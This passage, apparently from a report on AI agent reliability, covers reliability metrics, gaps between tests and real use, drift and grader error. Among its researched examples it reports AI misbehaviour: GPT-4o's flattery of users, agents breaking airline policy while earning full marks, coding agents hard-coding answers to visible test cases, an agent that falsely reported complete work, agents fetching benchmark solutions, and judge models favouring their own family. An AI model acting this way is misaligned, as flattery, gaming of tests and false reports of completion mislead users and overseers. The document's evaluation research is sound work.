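|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they used each action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e to the power of −v, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
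| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, in bands of similar confidence |
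| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that had any |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The team left safety out because averaging it in would give an excellent score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

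These measures can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy, as outcome consistency does. When an agent runs a task five times, the task scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also scores 1 for five failures, because the result never varies.

The preprint used a different formula, which divided a small-sample estimate of variance by the largest variance possible at that success rate. The result exceeded 1 whenever a task's runs disagreed at all, so every such task scored zero. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the study, explains the correction. Older quotations of the study's consistency scores use the faulty formula.

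The team tested its 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions have short factual answers, and finding them may require an agent to search the web, read files and run code. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. To test robustness, it had GPT-4o rewrite each request the way real users write, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. It also made tools fail and changed details such as date formats and field names.

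### What the tests found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final version and found a noticeable jump in accuracy for all four. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

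Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent succeeds on 74.6% of tasks, so it is not the most accurate.

**Consistency.** The highest outcome consistency score on the tracker is 0.87. With five runs per task, that means the agent passed some runs and failed others on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, depending on how evenly the runs split. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in which actions they chose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

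**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but the faults may have been too mild to reveal differences between agents. In the team's published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls run into a fault, but the surrounding software then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent has to deal with a failure in about 2% of calls.

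Rewording the request made a bigger difference. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The team's explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it tends to choose the right one even if it reads a request slightly differently, whereas an agent searching the open web can take completely different steps. If that is right, the refund agent should tolerate odd phrasing fairly well as long as its tasks stay narrow.

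On safety, each provider's most capable models had the highest compliance. The measure counts broken rules even when nobody is harmed, such as when an agent skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder.

### Stated confidence and actual success

If agents could tell which of their own answers were wrong, a company could accept the answers they were confident in and send the rest to a person. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had each agent finish a task and then immediately rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Some other methods need access to a model's internal probabilities, which the providers of most leading models don't offer.

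An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose the refund agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence after every refund. Its calibration is perfect, but the retailer can't use that number to find the wrong refunds. If it reported 60% after the correct refunds and 50% after the wrong ones, its calibration would be poor, but the retailer could catch every error by checking the refunds marked 50%.

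The team reports that calibration, which started out poor, has improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, and the newer Claude models had improved only modestly. Calibration was better on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its chances of success.

Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench and mostly stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Guessing would score 0.5, and the tracker's scores run from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which got 80.0% of tasks right, scored 0.54. In the team's check on τ-bench, most agents did no better by handing over the tasks they were least sure of than by handing over tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did slightly better. With 26 tasks and few failures among the best models, the check could easily have missed a weak signal, but probably not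 a strong one.

Confidence without discrimination is nearly useless to the retailer for choosing which conversations to review. Suppose 1% of its 60,000 conversations fail and staff review the 6,000 in which the agent was least confident. If confidence is unrelated to success, they will find about 60 of the 600 failures, as many as they would expect in a random sample of the same size.

An agent that succeeds on a share a of its tasks and reports that share as its confidence every time gets a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). For 80% accuracy this is 0.84, but the agent with that accuracy scored lower, at 0.81. On the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents beat this simple rule, assuming that the accuracy and confidence figures come from the same runs. For most of these agents, a company would have learned more from the agent's past success rate than from asking for its confidence after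 each task.

### How firm the gap between accuracy and reliability is

The main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, depends partly on how the scales work. An agent that gets everything wrong has 0% accuracy but is perfectly consistent, and if it also reports zero confidence in its answers, it is perfectly predictable. Weak agents therefore start high on the reliability scale and have less room to improve. Every agent on the tracker, including the weakest, already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness.

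The measures are also less independent of accuracy than the team intended. If an agent always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its Brier score rises from about 0.37 to 0.82, although it is no better at recognising its mistakes. The tracker shows a similar pattern, with predictability between 0.43 and 0.59 for the three least accurate agents and around 0.8 for the most accurate. Some of the modest gain in overall reliability therefore probably reflects higher accuracy, which makes the team's case stronger.

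The corrected outcome scores are more favourable to the newer models. The four most accurate agents on the tracker, which get 75% to 80% of tasks right, also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. Repeatable success seems to have improved along with accuracy, but it is still far from what an unattended refund agent needs.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one harness for each, so a better harness might change the results. Turning off the randomness in word choice probably made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. On GAIA, agents could reach a file containing the correct answer, and many went straight to websites that host the benchmark's solutions. The team blocked access to both for the final version. The newest model in the study dates from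 May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a forecast of the demands on the system and a description of the conditions. The Princeton team argues that none of these is settled for AI agents in general, so its overall score of 0.87 is not a probability. A retailer is better placed, since it can define a wrong refund and draw a sample from 60,000 real conversations a month.

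In *New Paper*, their own account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan include among the reasons they could be wrong that separate reliability measures may stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. But they think agents working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the nature of their failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that current designs are on the way there. They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

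For the refund agent, 99.9% accuracy would still mean 60 failures a month, while 99.999% would mean about one every seven weeks. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 3,000 cases without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, and 300,000, or five months of its live traffic, to support 99.999%.

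## Why test cases differ from real use

The calculations in the previous section assumed that test cases resemble what customers ask. If they don't, even a perfect score on 30,000 cases can be a poor guide to how often the agent fails in production.

The most useful evidence on how tests differ from real use comes from developers that have published what their tests showed before a failure. Most reports of public incidents leave this out. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?*, a news article, recounts how Starbucks dropped a stock tool that confused oat milk with whole milk, and how Canadian courts ordered Air Canada to refund a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Neither account includes whether the company had tested for such mistakes. The tools may have failed their tests or never been tested, so without further evidence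 these incidents can't count as failures that passed internal tests.

### Cases written by the builders

Staff can only write test cases for situations they think of. Nobody at the retailer thought of a customer with two similar kettles, so the suite had no test for that. Sometimes developers know about a risk and still have no test for it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT was not fully an agent, since it mostly replied rather than acted, but the update went through the same kind of release process that agents do.

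OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. OpenAI ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with separate safety evaluations. Experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in live use. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its word for the model's flattery, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

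The A/B test used real users, so its weakness was in what OpenAI measured. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also just added thumbs ratings to the model's training signals, so the test partly measured what the training had aimed to increase.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April. By the weekend, users were noticing excessive praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). On Sunday, OpenAI concluded from its monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a weekend of live use exposed the update to far more kinds of conversation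 than a small trial could.

### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

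This can hide a fault even when the right case is in the suite. Suppose the retailer adds the kettle case. The simulator may write in its first message that the cracked kettle is the $50 one, bought for a sister, which makes the right order easy for the agent to find. A real customer might write only that her kettle is broken and she wants her money back. The agent then passes the test but still refunds the wrong kettle in real use.

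Simulated users can also make agents look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out τ-bench's retail tasks with an agent. Compared with the results from these people, tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on challenging ones. The underestimate may arise because a person who objects to a mistake gives the agent a second chance, which matters most when the task is hard.

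Changing only the simulator shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. If the retailer switched simulators between two versions of its agent, it could easily mistake the simulator's effect for a change in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulators represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately. A good average score could therefore hide failures that mainly affect some groups of customers.

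### Clean data and working tools

The retailer's test database is a copy in which every order is complete, and its simulated payment system always responds. In production, records can be wrong or out of date, services time out, and customers return to a conversation the next day.

An agent can react to an error message when a tool fails, but wrong data that looks normal is harder to handle. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this by corrupting the record a booking agent used to tell which steps were finished or blocked. At the lower of two corruption rates, the agent left out 22 steps, including 16 because it followed a false instruction that the step was already done or blocked. At the higher rate, it left out 54 steps, including 40 for the same reason. In the other cases, the surrounding software refused a booking.

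The experiment used one model on an artificial task, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the refund agent could fail in the same way if a record wrongly marked a refund as paid. It would tell the customer her money was on its way, and no system would report an error.

Test cases can also leave out the passage of time, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains three changes from the spring of 2026 that made the product worse. One of them, on 26 March, affected sessions left idle for over an hour. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it took each step. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug made the software delete it at every turn for the rest of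 the session. As the agent kept working, it had less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole system, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but a programmer can create one just by taking a long lunch break.

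### Checks on the final result

A test that checks only the final result of a run can miss a rule the agent broke along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 had earned full marks but a language model acting as judge had flagged a violation of procedure. Closer analysis confirmed violations in 30 of them. The most common problem, with 13 instances, was offering compensation or taking other actions that the policy didn't allow. In 11, the agent misstated the cancellation rules or what the insurance covered. In 7, the customer agreed to a transfer or cancellation that the agent never carried out. Because the sample included only flagged conversations, it doesn't show how common violations are among all conversations that earn full marks.

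A passenger who wrongly believes that her insurance covers a cancellation may not find out for months, and comparing databases on the day can't reveal the mistake. Other violations hardly matter. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a Claude model broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. In another example, the agent added $248 and $259 itself instead of using the required calculator, and got the correct total of $507. The retailer would have to decide which rules to check separately, and the rule on verifying identity is an obvious candidate.

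A wrong final answer can also pass if the test asks too little of it. Thoughtworks worked on a healthcare platform where insurance analysts asked questions in plain language and an agent turned them into database queries. A clinical reviewer wanted readmission rates since January 2024 for patients with congestive heart failure in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public health insurance programme Medicare. The agent returned a reasonable-looking number, in which the reviewer found three mistakes:

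- It included members of Original Medicare, the government-run form.
- It used an old list of diagnosis codes that left out newly added codes for heart failure.
- It counted from a year earlier than she had asked.

The evaluation had missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the output looked plausible. A readmission rate is a percentage, so it can look normal even when the query counts the wrong patients. Testing the query on a small invented set of patients, with the correct rate worked out by hand, could have exposed the mistakes about membership and dates.

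Thoughtworks traced the errors to two parts of the system that belonged to different teams. It recommends separate tests for the medical definitions, the interpretation of the request, the query and the result. The account comes from a consultancy promoting its own method. It gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the agent had been making these mistakes or how many earlier answers they affected.

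### Tuning until the known cases pass

Engineers can fix every fault that a test suite reveals and still leave most of the agent's faults in place. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this problem in *AgentSWE* by having AI coding agents build or improve other agents. In ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, the coding agent builds a complete agent from a written requirement. In another ten it adds features to an existing agent, and in the other five it tries to raise a score on an existing benchmark. The coding agent can use 150 test cases during development, and another 365 are hidden.

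For each of the ten tasks that start from scratch, the coding agent gets the requirement and two visible cases. It can submit up to ten versions and receives a score and comments on each version. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases, giving partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main comparison, five models each attempted all ten tasks once, for 50 builds in total.

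Eleven of the 50 builds ended development with at least 90 points on the visible cases, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The hidden-case average for all 50 was 11.2, so the other 39 averaged about 11.6. In this sample, a very high visible score did not indicate a better agent.

One of the eleven agents, built by the model Qwen3.6 to analyse databases, had finished with 96 points. The agent recognised the two visible cases by phrases in the request and ran queries written specifically for them. Five of the six hidden cases matched neither set of phrases, and it stopped after a hundredth of a second. On the sixth, it looked for a table that didn't exist.

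Many of the other agents also failed to run properly. Of the 270 hidden-case runs that left a trace, 157 (58.1%) failed a basic validity check and scored zero, nearly always because the agent exited with an error or ran out of time. That share is for all the builds that started from nothing, so the share for the eleven with high visible scores may differ. A retailer would also notice an agent that crashes much sooner than one that refunds the wrong item. But some failures in AgentSWE were harder to notice. One agent, which was supposed to document changes to software, left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case and still reported that its work was complete.

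The drop from 90 to 9.9 is larger than the retailer should expect from its own suite, because there are only two visible cases and the hidden ones were designed to cover parts of the requirement that those two leave out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the test materials, which Wang and colleagues checked and revised. It also graded these ten tasks and was one of the five models that built the agents.

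The five tasks about raising a benchmark score give a fairer comparison. They provide 10 to 50 visible cases from the same pool as the hidden ones. On average, the coding agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of the gap came from selecting the version with the best visible score. The researchers also found solutions tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 builds. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and applied a prepared plan to each familiar type. That build gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

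Human engineers can do a milder version of this without meaning to. If the lamp case fails, someone at the retailer may add an instruction to check the 30-day limit for lamps. The case then passes, but the agent is no better at checking the limit for other products, such as toasters.

### Drift after release

Drift is a change after release in the model, tools, data or users that makes earlier test results less informative. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update the test suite. An agent that still refunds a lamp after 20 days will keep passing, and one that correctly refuses will fail. The Thoughtworks case involved the same kind of problem, because new diagnosis codes had appeared and the agent's list had not been updated.

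Drift can also start with the company that supplies the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. In late August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word. A business that tested its agent on one of these models in July could have received worse answers a few weeks later without changing anything.

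Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures, and tries them on a small group first. These evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

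The other two Claude Code changes from 2026 show how a supplier's product decisions can have a similar effect. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change. Because the tests had detected the loss of quality, this was more a misjudgment of what users wanted than a failure that the tests missed.

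On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, after several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After the release, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, which the original tests had missed.

Complaints alone don't prove drift. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", while OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release. Claude Code users who complained in 2026 were right. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But Anthropic couldn't at first tell the reports from normal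 variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

The developers' dates show how long each change affected users.

| Change | Live from | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April, complete about a day later | 4 to 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
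| Dropped words in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 to 10 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning lost after a break in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

User feedback prompted or helped all of these investigations. That makes the list unrepresentative, because companies write post-mortems about faults that many people noticed. A less noticeable error, like the kettle refund, could last much longer than 34 days and never appear in a post-mortem.

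### What better test suites can fix

Better test suites would address some of these causes. A broader set of evaluations found the damage from the instruction to keep replies short, and Anthropic could have run it before the release. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters. The retailer can add test cases with two similar orders from the same customer, half-finished records, and conversations that resume the next day. Cases drawn from real conversations would also cover situations that its staff would never have invented, though rare ones would still be missing.

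Tests that check only the final result need more checks per case, not more cases. A grader that looks only at the database will miss a skipped identity check whether it grades 300 cases or 3,000. Running more conversations with the same simulated customer won't make that customer less cooperative, either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons, but calls for tests with people to support any claim about real users.

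Showing a coding agent more test cases also doesn't reliably stop it from tuning to them. On two AgentSWE tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of cases the agent could see and scored the results on the same hidden cases.

| Visible cases | Translating scientific PDFs | Turning documents into slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

The first two cases helped a lot, and the next two did not. Each figure averages only three builds, so the fall for slides may be chance. The experiment also stopped at four cases, so it can't show what 300 would do. The hidden second set from the previous section addresses the problem more directly.

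Faults found in testing may also go unfixed. In eight of the ten AgentSWE builds where DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to an existing agent, the feedback on visible cases identified a broken requirement, but the finished agent still failed that requirement on the hidden cases.

Enlarging the test suite before release helps least with drift. No test in July 2025 could have revealed a routing error that began on 5 August. The bug that dropped words was also hard to catch, because it appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. A test has to run on the systems customers use, after the change has happened, which is why Anthropic plans to run its evaluations continuously in production. Even there, a fault that affects few requests is easy to miss. If each of the retailer's 300 cases had needed one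 request to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August, only two or three would have gone to the wrong servers, and the agent might have passed those cases anyway.

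## When the automated grader is wrong

A test suite can include a case that triggers a failure and still miss it if the grader passes the run. Graders also sometimes fail runs in which the agent did everything right, so a score can be too low as well as too high.

### What a grader can check

A grader can reach a different verdict depending on whether it checks the agent's final message, the transcript or the database. Suppose the refund agent ends the desk-lamp case by telling the customer that her $40 is on its way. The transcript shows that the agent called the refund tool with the right order number and amount, and that the tool returned "request received". But this payment system needs a second call to confirm each refund. The agent never made that call, so the orders database contains no refund.

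A grader that reads only the final message will pass this run. One that reads the transcript may catch the mistake, but only if its instructions mention the second call. A program that checks the database for a $40 refund will fail the run because that refund is missing, whatever the reason. The check has to be specific, though, because a program that accepted any refund would have passed the run based on the $35 refund for the wrong kettle.

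Programs, people and language models can all use any of this evidence, but they are good at different things. The table draws partly on Anthropic's comparison of the three.

| Grader | Good at | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact facts, such as the amount refunded; fast, cheap and repeatable | Rejects correct results in an unexpected form; checks only what someone wrote into it |
| Person | Judgments that need knowledge of the business | Slow and expensive; overlooks things |
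| Language model | Free text, such as whether the agent explained the policy clearly | Can change its verdict; needs comparison with experts |

Human reviewers can miss many defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in the same 80 conversations with an agent that takes coffee orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with only eight in common.

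### Missed failures and false alarms

Two numbers describe how often a grader is wrong. Its detection rate is the share of wrong runs that it fails, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right runs that it fails. Suppose a new version of the refund agent is wrong in 5% of runs, and the grader has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In 60,000 runs, the verdicts would be:

| | Grader fails the run | Grader passes the run | Total |
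|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was wrong | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Agent was right | 1,140 | 55,860 | 57,000 |
| Total | 3,540 | 56,460 | 60,000 |

The reported failure rate is 3,540/60,000, or 5.9%. That is close to the true 5% only because the false alarms more than offset the missed failures. The 600 wrong runs that pass are 1% of all runs. Almost a third of the reported failures are false alarms, and engineers who try to fix them may damage correct behaviour.

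This grader would fail even a perfect agent on 2% of cases, so a perfect agent would miss the retailer's 98% gate about four times in ten and pass all 300 cases only about once in 430 attempts. The refund agent's original score of 300 out of 300 is therefore evidence that the retailer's graders probably rarely fail a correct run, but they may also pass too many wrong ones. If they never fail a correct run and detect 80% of failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the agent's failure rate of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, instead of 1%. At a detection rate of 60%, the limit is about 1.7%, or 1,000 failures a month.

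A company that knows both rates can correct the reported figure. Let p be the true failure rate, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the reported failure rate. Reported failures consist of wrong runs that the grader caught and right runs that it failed by mistake:

r = dp + f(1 − p) = f + (d − f)p.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by d − f gives

p = (r − f)/(d − f).

In the example, p = (0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.039/0.78, which is 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction in this form. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

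Suppose the detection rate is really 60%, but the retailer still believes it is 80%. If the grader reports 5.9%, the true failure rate is 0.039/0.58, or 6.7%, and about 1,600 wrong runs in 60,000 have passed, not the 600 the retailer would estimate. If instead the agent is still wrong in 5% of runs, the reported rate falls from 5.9% to 4.9%. The manager would see an improvement of one percentage point, although the agent is no better and missed failures have doubled to 1,200.

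An error in the false-alarm rate can matter even more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly fails 4% of correct runs instead of 2%, the same reported failure rate of 5.9% corresponds to a true rate of only 2.5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a company rarely knows these rates and has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled as right or wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated them for GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether remarks by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar, a detection rate of 87%, and wrongly matched three of the 94 labelled dissimilar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

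Even these samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With three false alarms in 94, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. If the refund grader had the same record and flagged 5.9% of runs as failures, the corrected failure rate would be 5.6% at the low end and negative at the high end. The retailer would need many more labelled runs, especially correct ones, to measure a failure rate of a few percent.

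The correction also depends on how well the grader separates right from wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is small. If those rates are 30% and 20%, a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* adds that the correction assumes both rates stay constant across everything the grader judges. A new agent version may break this assumption by making different mistakes. A grader that catches 80% of refunds for the wrong amount may catch a much smaller share of refunds to the wrong order. Live conversations also differ from test cases, so they need their own labelled sample.

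### Language models as graders

The retailer's grader gives the right verdict on 97.1% of runs, but a grader that passed every run would be right on 95% of them, because the agent is right that often. If the real grader's detection rate dropped from 80% to 60%, its share of right verdicts would fall by only one point, to 96.1%.

Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

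κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader that passes everything scores 0. The retailer's grader scores 0.72, or 0.59 with the lower detection rate.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models from nine developers as graders, using about 541,000 judgments. One of its three benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers for which human experts had chosen the better answer or declared a tie. The models agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain part of the difference, because the agreement percentages leave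 them out.

On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, raw agreement ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a model that judges chat replies well can still judge facts poorly. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from passing or failing a refund, so the retailer would have to test its grader on its own cases.

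Earlier studies had found that language models favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this, with a correlation below 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict for every model. They used a single set of grading instructions, so other instructions might bring the preference back. Some models favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced. A team that compares replies from two versions of an agent can show the grader each pair in both orders.

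Models can also favour answers from their own family (models by the same developer). *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was small in absolute terms, but about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with 7,489 verdicts, judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable, but this didn't substantially change how the tested models compared.

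The effect was larger in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked anonymised answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.31. The study couldn't separate a judge's preference for its family's answers from its preference for its own. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers without detailed grading criteria, so the criteria weren't the cause.

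### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A language model that grades the same run twice can give different verdicts. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that task, and for 28% of tasks more than a fifth did. The models were small and older, and the test was hard because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. The order of the answers was also shuffled between repeats, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position.

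*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports even less consistency on MT-Bench. Its most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Random changes in grading matter less in an average. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but models next to each other in the ranking often differed by no more than the width of these intervals. For the retailer, a grader with random errors might give a fairly stable overall score while marking different runs as failures each time.

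Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces the randomness. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repeats on average for the majority to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. But a grader that always accepts a polite message as proof of a refund will pass the unconfirmed lamp refund all 11 times.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models that graded each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores for 97.3% of answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores agreed less with human ratings. Of the 21 models Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias, yet were still highly repeatable. Both would have satisfied the companies in VentureBeat's June survey that judged their evaluations mainly by consistency.

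### Mistakes that the agent and the grader share

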